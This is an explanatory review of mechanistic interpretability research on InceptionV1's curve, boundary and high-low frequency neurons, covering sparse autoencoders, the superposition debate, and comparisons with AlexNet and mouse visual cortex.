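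They also trained a new network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to respond equally at every angle. Its accuracy was "abysmal" because nobody had tuned it, but the layer corresponding to mixed3b still learned counterparts of the curve, boundary, divot and oriented fur detectors. The design guaranteed the rotated copies but not what they would detect, so the result supports the claim that these are natural families for a network to learn, though the comparison relies on visual resemblance.

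### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, describe an attempt to write a curve circuit from scratch, which they should have been able to do if they had read the original circuit correctly. In their account, Gabor filters combine into line-like units, these into lines and early curves, and those into the curve detectors of mixed3b. At each step, a neuron has positive weights along the path of the shape it detects.

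Olah wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network on this plan, without copying InceptionV1's values. According to the slides for Olah's 2020 talk, the program rebuilt hundreds of neurons over five layers. The network has around 50,000 weights, but rotating a few templates can generate most of them. The artificial detectors responded much like InceptionV1's to drawn curves with a range of radii and angles, but were less tolerant of varied colours and textures.

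The rebuilt network shows that the steps the researchers read from InceptionV1's weights are enough to detect curves, but a different set of weights could produce similar responses. The evidence that InceptionV1 itself uses these steps comes from its own weights. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, a philosophical work on explaining AI systems, therefore slightly overstates the result in taking the reconstruction to show that the analysis accurately reflects how the original circuit works.

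Editing the original network tests cause and effect more directly. In his talk, Olah reported that removing a detector for right-facing heads with necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. That circuit lies beyond the five layers the catalogue covers.

### What weights alone cannot show

The network multiplies each weight by its input's activation, so a weight has an effect only when its input is active. For example, a weight of 5 from an inactive neuron adds nothing, while a weight of 0.5 from a neuron with an activation of 8 adds 4. Ranking connections by weight can therefore overstate inputs that rarely fire and understate weaker connections from very active neurons. The weights also don't show which inputs tend to fire together in photographs. Finding out how active the inputs are, or which ones fire together, requires running images through the network. *Visualizing Weights*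 suggests calculating how strongly one neuron influences another on a particular image, or the greatest influence it could have on any image.

Nobody examines the many small weights. A neuron in the 5x5 branch of mixed3b has 256 × 25 = 6,400 expanded weights from mixed3a, and the online catalogue shows the grids for only the 50 strongest of the 256 inputs. *Visualizing Weights* says that nobody knows how much of the explanation lies in the other weights. Polysemantic neurons make the problem worse. Olah and colleagues point out in *Zoom In* that if two connected neurons each have five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships.

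Later work on language models has made this concern more pressing. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study weights that arise because features share neurons, and consider them a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining a whole model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* adds that a neuron can contribute to different features in different contexts, so its weights have no single interpretation.

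One response is to train networks with far fewer connections, a hope already raised in *Visualizing Weights*. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of the weights in their language models to be zero during training. For several simple tasks, they recovered small circuits whose neurons often matched recognisable concepts. Because those models were sparse from the start, they cannot show how much the small weights matter in InceptionV1.

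## Later re-examinations with sparse autoencoders, retrained networks and mouse visual cortex

Re-examination of the catalogue began with the ten curve detectors of mixed3b. Researchers expected to spend a week studying them for a 2020 article in the Circuits thread, but spent months.

### Drawn curves and corners

When the researchers rotated photographs that excited a curve detector, its activation rose and fell in a bell shape around its preferred angle, and as it fell, another detector in the family became active. They then drew artificial curves to vary angle and radius separately. Tighter curves excited a detector over a wider range of angles, as expected, since a tight curve contains more directions than a shallow one and a full circle contains them all.

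A neuron could pass these tests by responding to any shape with the right tilt, so the researchers also drew corners made of two straight lines. A corner excited a detector when one of its lines ran along the preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole corner came closest to that curve. Each step in rounding the corner raised the activation further.

These results are good evidence that the label fits and that any second function is rare. But the family makes up less than 1% of the catalogue, and its preferred angles don't cover the full circle. They leave two large gaps on one side and smaller ones on the opposite side. The researchers suggested that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two different angles, help to fill these gaps.

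### Splitting neurons with sparse autoencoders

Double curve neurons look like a mild case of polysemanticity, which the Circuits researchers suspected was due to superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across several neurons. This works because any one image contains only a few of the features the network can detect, though features that share neurons interfere somewhat when they occur together.

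A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such patterns. Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* was the first study to apply the method to all five layers of the catalogue. It approximates the activations x at one position of the image as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern across the neurons, each f is the strength of that feature at this position, and b is a constant. Training reduces the sum of the approximation error and a penalty, which is roughly λ times the sum of all the f values. The penalty pushes most f values to zero, so the approximation uses only a few features at each position.

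Gorton set the number of features in advance at twice the number of neurons for conv2d0, four times for conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight times for the last two layers. Gorton trained each autoencoder on five billion sets of activations from ImageNet photographs. To save computation, Gorton used only the 3x3 branch of mixed3a and the 5x5 branch of mixed3b. The main results therefore cover 544 of the 1,056 neurons and leave out, for example, the black-and-white versus colour detectors of mixed3a.

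The new curve features are the most carefully measured result. Gorton reused the drawn curves from 2020 and found features that closely match the known neurons, along with others whose preferred angles fall between those of the known neurons.

In conv2d1, Gorton found a feature that responds fairly cleanly to brightness gradients. The neuron most involved in it is neuron 44, which was uncategorised. The autoencoder split this neuron into brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and complex Gabors. The catalogue already names all of these kinds of detector, so the result refines how neurons are assigned to categories without changing the categories themselves. In mixed3b, neuron 376 responds to boundaries, most strongly to those with fur on one side. It split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one at the same angle.

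Neuron 359 in mixed3b, a double curve detector, split mainly into three features. Two respond to single curves, and the third still responds to both. Gorton suspected the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more with larger penalties. As the penalty rose, the double curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. This supports reading the neuron as a mixture of two detectors. It also shows that the features found depend partly on the penalty the researcher chooses, and nothing in InceptionV1 determines the right value.

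Gorton presents these as examples and does not measure how often features are clearer than neurons. The shortcut of training autoencoders on single branches also relied on the mistaken assumption that a feature's neurons would sit together in one branch. When Gorton later trained an autoencoder on the whole of mixed3b, even the feature most concentrated in the 5x5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Some features had almost none there, and many seemed to span several branches. The features already found remain valid, but single-branch autoencoders miss others. Curve features were among the most concentrated in the 5x5 branch, where curve-related neurons are also concentrated.

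Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, looked for branch specialisation in the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. These autoencoders keep only the 32 strongest features at each position instead of relying on a sparsity penalty. The 5x5 branch of mixed4a appeared to specialise in complex geometric shapes, and the 5x5 branch of mixed4b in animals with a particular pose or place in the image. Colour features in mixed4d drew heavily on the 1x1 branch. These are again selected examples, and the standard is loose. Bozoukov counts one feature as specialised with about 40% of its weight in the 5x5 branch. The study extends the pattern to later layers but does not test any family in the catalogue.

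### One angle instead of many detectors

A sparse autoencoder represents each feature as a single direction, a fixed pattern that can only become stronger or weaker. This suits something that is either present or absent, but a curve's angle varies continuously. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) therefore give each feature a block of several directions. The strength of a block's activity indicates whether a curve is present, and the position within the block gives the direction the curve faces.

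They trained such a model on InceptionV1 and found a single block that stayed active for drawn curves at every angle. In their view, the curve neurons and Gorton's features are both fragments of this one continuous variable. The block had 16 dimensions, far more than are needed to represent a circle, so they broke its activity down into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on as the curve turns through a full circle. The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation, or 89% in total.

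A simple calculation illustrates how separate detectors could read from one such code. Let θ be the difference between a curve's angle and a neuron's preferred angle. If the neuron used only the first wave, its input would be cos θ, which is positive up to 90 degrees on either side. Now add the other two waves, scaled by the square roots of their shares relative to the first:

input = cos θ + 0.55 cos 2θ + 0.45 cos 3θ

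This is positive only within about 54 degrees of the preferred angle, so after the ReLU the neuron fires for a limited range of angles, much as a curve detector does. Changing the preferred angle gives another detector from the same waves, so the code could be used to build ten detectors or a hundred.

The number of curve detectors therefore depends on the tool. It can be ten neurons, a larger number of autoencoder features that varies with the settings, or one block. Percentages such as "2% of the layer" describe the share of neurons the network uses for a family, not how many different things it can detect. The grouping itself is well supported, because a method with no labels for angle also grouped the ten neurons that Olah's team had put together by eye.

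The size of the block weakens this evidence somewhat, because sixteen dimensions could hold the activity of all ten neurons even if they were separate detectors. Fel and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data with known underlying factors. Their blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each factor, compared with about 53% for a standard autoencoder. But they built those data from continuous shapes as well as single directions, so the test shows that the method works when such shapes exist but doesn't show that InceptionV1 contains them. Their work on this network covers only curves. Colour contrast detectors, which vary in hue as well as angle, would be a natural next case.

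### Superposition or poor training

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata rejected superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's unclear neurons. Cammarata, who co-wrote the catalogue and *Structuring Sparsity*, had previously accepted that explanation. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

His main evidence is a retrained network. He kept InceptionV1's size and training data but added later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, which larger networks divided among several neurons. If lack of space forced networks to pack unrelated things together, the small ones should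 have been the most tangled instead.

Cammarata also reinterprets the example that introduced superposition in *Zoom In*, where a car detector feeds into a set of dog neurons. He and Olah had assumed that later neurons recovered the car from this combination. He now says that none do, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right kind. Retraining the original architecture still produced messy deep layers, but the least clear neurons he followed had started by responding to one thing and then expanded to neighbouring things, so he concludes that the mixtures are not arbitrary.

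This could also explain some of Gorton's findings. Two curves at different angles are related, and the parts of neuron 44 are all changes in brightness or colour across a small patch. An autoencoder with more features than neurons is also designed to divide activity into many parts, so finding many parts does not prove that the network stored them separately. If a curve's angle is continuous, the features in the gaps may just be more measurements of that angle.

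Whether or not superposition is the cause, Gorton's findings are still a problem for interpreting the network one neuron at a time. The parts of neuron 44 were easier to describe than the whole, and someone who looked only at single neurons would wrongly conclude that the network barely detects curves at certain angles.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemanticity can occur without superposition. If one neuron computes A + B and another computes A − B, each responds to both features, but there are only two features for two neurons, so superposition isn't needed. Gorton's examples are good evidence that some early neurons are polysemantic, but much weaker evidence that these layers hold more features than neurons, because Gorton set the number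 of features in advance.

The retraining result is strongest for the late layers, where the original neurons were least clear. The catalogue's five layers were already mostly readable. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) also points to a difference between early and late layers, based on comparing the images that most excite a feature with those that most inhibit it. The two seem related in InceptionV1's early layers but arbitrarily paired in late ones, both for single neurons and for directions found by a clustering program.

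The clear neurons in a retrained network show that tangled ones are avoidable at this size, but we cannot learn from them what neuron 44 does in the original, because the two networks are different. Cammarata's explanation does fit the messy filters of conv2d0, which Olah's team had already blamed on poor training. For the five layers, his essay challenges the usual explanation of the leftover neurons more than it challenges the families.

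Much of the wider argument concerns language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, describes language-model neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarise. In reply, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In four model families, larger models needed more neurons for each piece of text, but a smaller share of their total. Neither result is direct evidence about edge or curve detectors.

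### Blur boundaries in AlexNet

Another kind of support for high-low frequency detectors comes from researchers who were not looking for them. Entezari and Bair posted *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* in December 2019, a few months before the catalogue appeared. They started from a finding that some neurons in macaque visual area V4 respond more to blurred shapes than to sharp ones. They used AlexNet as a stand-in for the brain to study what such neurons might be detecting in natural scenes.

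Entezari and Bair showed the network 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur. In the second layer, 28 of 256 neurons responded more on average to shapes at some intermediate blur than to sharp or extremely blurred ones. They then searched about 36 million patches of photographs for those that most excited and most suppressed each neuron. Some neurons were most excited by a boundary with blur on one side and sharp texture on the other. The patches that most excited neuron 41 had a blurred or blank region at the lower left and texture at the upper right, and those that most suppressed it had the reverse.

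The shapes were a poor test for blur-boundary detectors, because blurring a whole image helps on one side of the boundary and hurts on the other. Entezari and Bair therefore inspected all 256 neurons by eye. They judged that detecting blur boundaries was the main role of 36 (14%) and a secondary role of another 16 (6%).

This closely matches the high-low frequency family, which makes up 6% of mixed3a. The higher share in AlexNet may partly reflect a broader category. Neuron 203, for example, prefers small red targets beside a featureless whitish area, so colour matters as well as texture. The count, like those in the catalogue, is subjective. But a separate team asking a different question described much the same family, so it is unlikely that Olah's team imposed it on the network. Entezari and Bair also predicted that such neurons could exist in the visual cortex.

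### Two-part neurons in the mouse

Evidence from mouse primary visual cortex partly supports that prediction. For *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), Ding, Tran and colleagues showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording from thousands of neurons at a time, then trained artificial networks to predict each neuron's response. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses, corrected for recording noise, was 0.71.

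They used this model to generate one image that should excite a neuron most, and 20 more that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping at least 85% of the predicted response. The next day they showed the images to the same neurons. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, reasonably close to the prediction.

The images showed that many neurons divide their field of view into two parts, one that must contain a fixed pattern and one that can contain different crops of a preferred texture. The researchers tested this description by building new images from it. Images with both a fixed part and a texture part produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, while images made only of texture produced 31%.

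In 76.5% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. The researchers then took outlines of birds from photographs and filled the birds and backgrounds with striped patterns. According to the model, 99.1% of the neurons responded most to an image containing a boundary. The two sides of the best boundary differed only in stripe fineness for 39.2% of the neurons, only in stripe angle for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Simulated classic simple and complex cells mostly preferred a single uniform pattern.

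In *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, the 2025 preprint of this study, Ding, Tran and colleagues see "a striking resemblance" between the mouse neurons and InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors. Both prefer fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, but the match is only partial. The mouse neurons are more selective than InceptionV1's detectors about what fills each side. Replacing the preferred texture with another neuron's cut the response to 74%, and replacing the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs cut it to 55%. Many of the mouse neurons are also sensitive to differences in angle. The striped boundaries were tested only in the model, not on the mice.

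The preprint also compares the wiring of the mouse cortex with its responses. Each neuron has a score for its tolerance for variation, with 0 typical of a simple cell and 1 of a complex cell. Across 706 connected pairs, the receiving neuron scored on average 0.16 higher than the sending one. For pairs that passed close to each other without connecting, the difference was 0.14. The effect is small and comes from only 19 sending neurons, but it is in the same direction as the step from Gabor filters to complex Gabors in InceptionV1. The data do not yet show how the two-part neurons get their preference for fine and coarse texture, so nobody can compare that circuit with the one in mixed3a. Ding and colleagues also leave open whether other species, such as monkeys, have such neurons.
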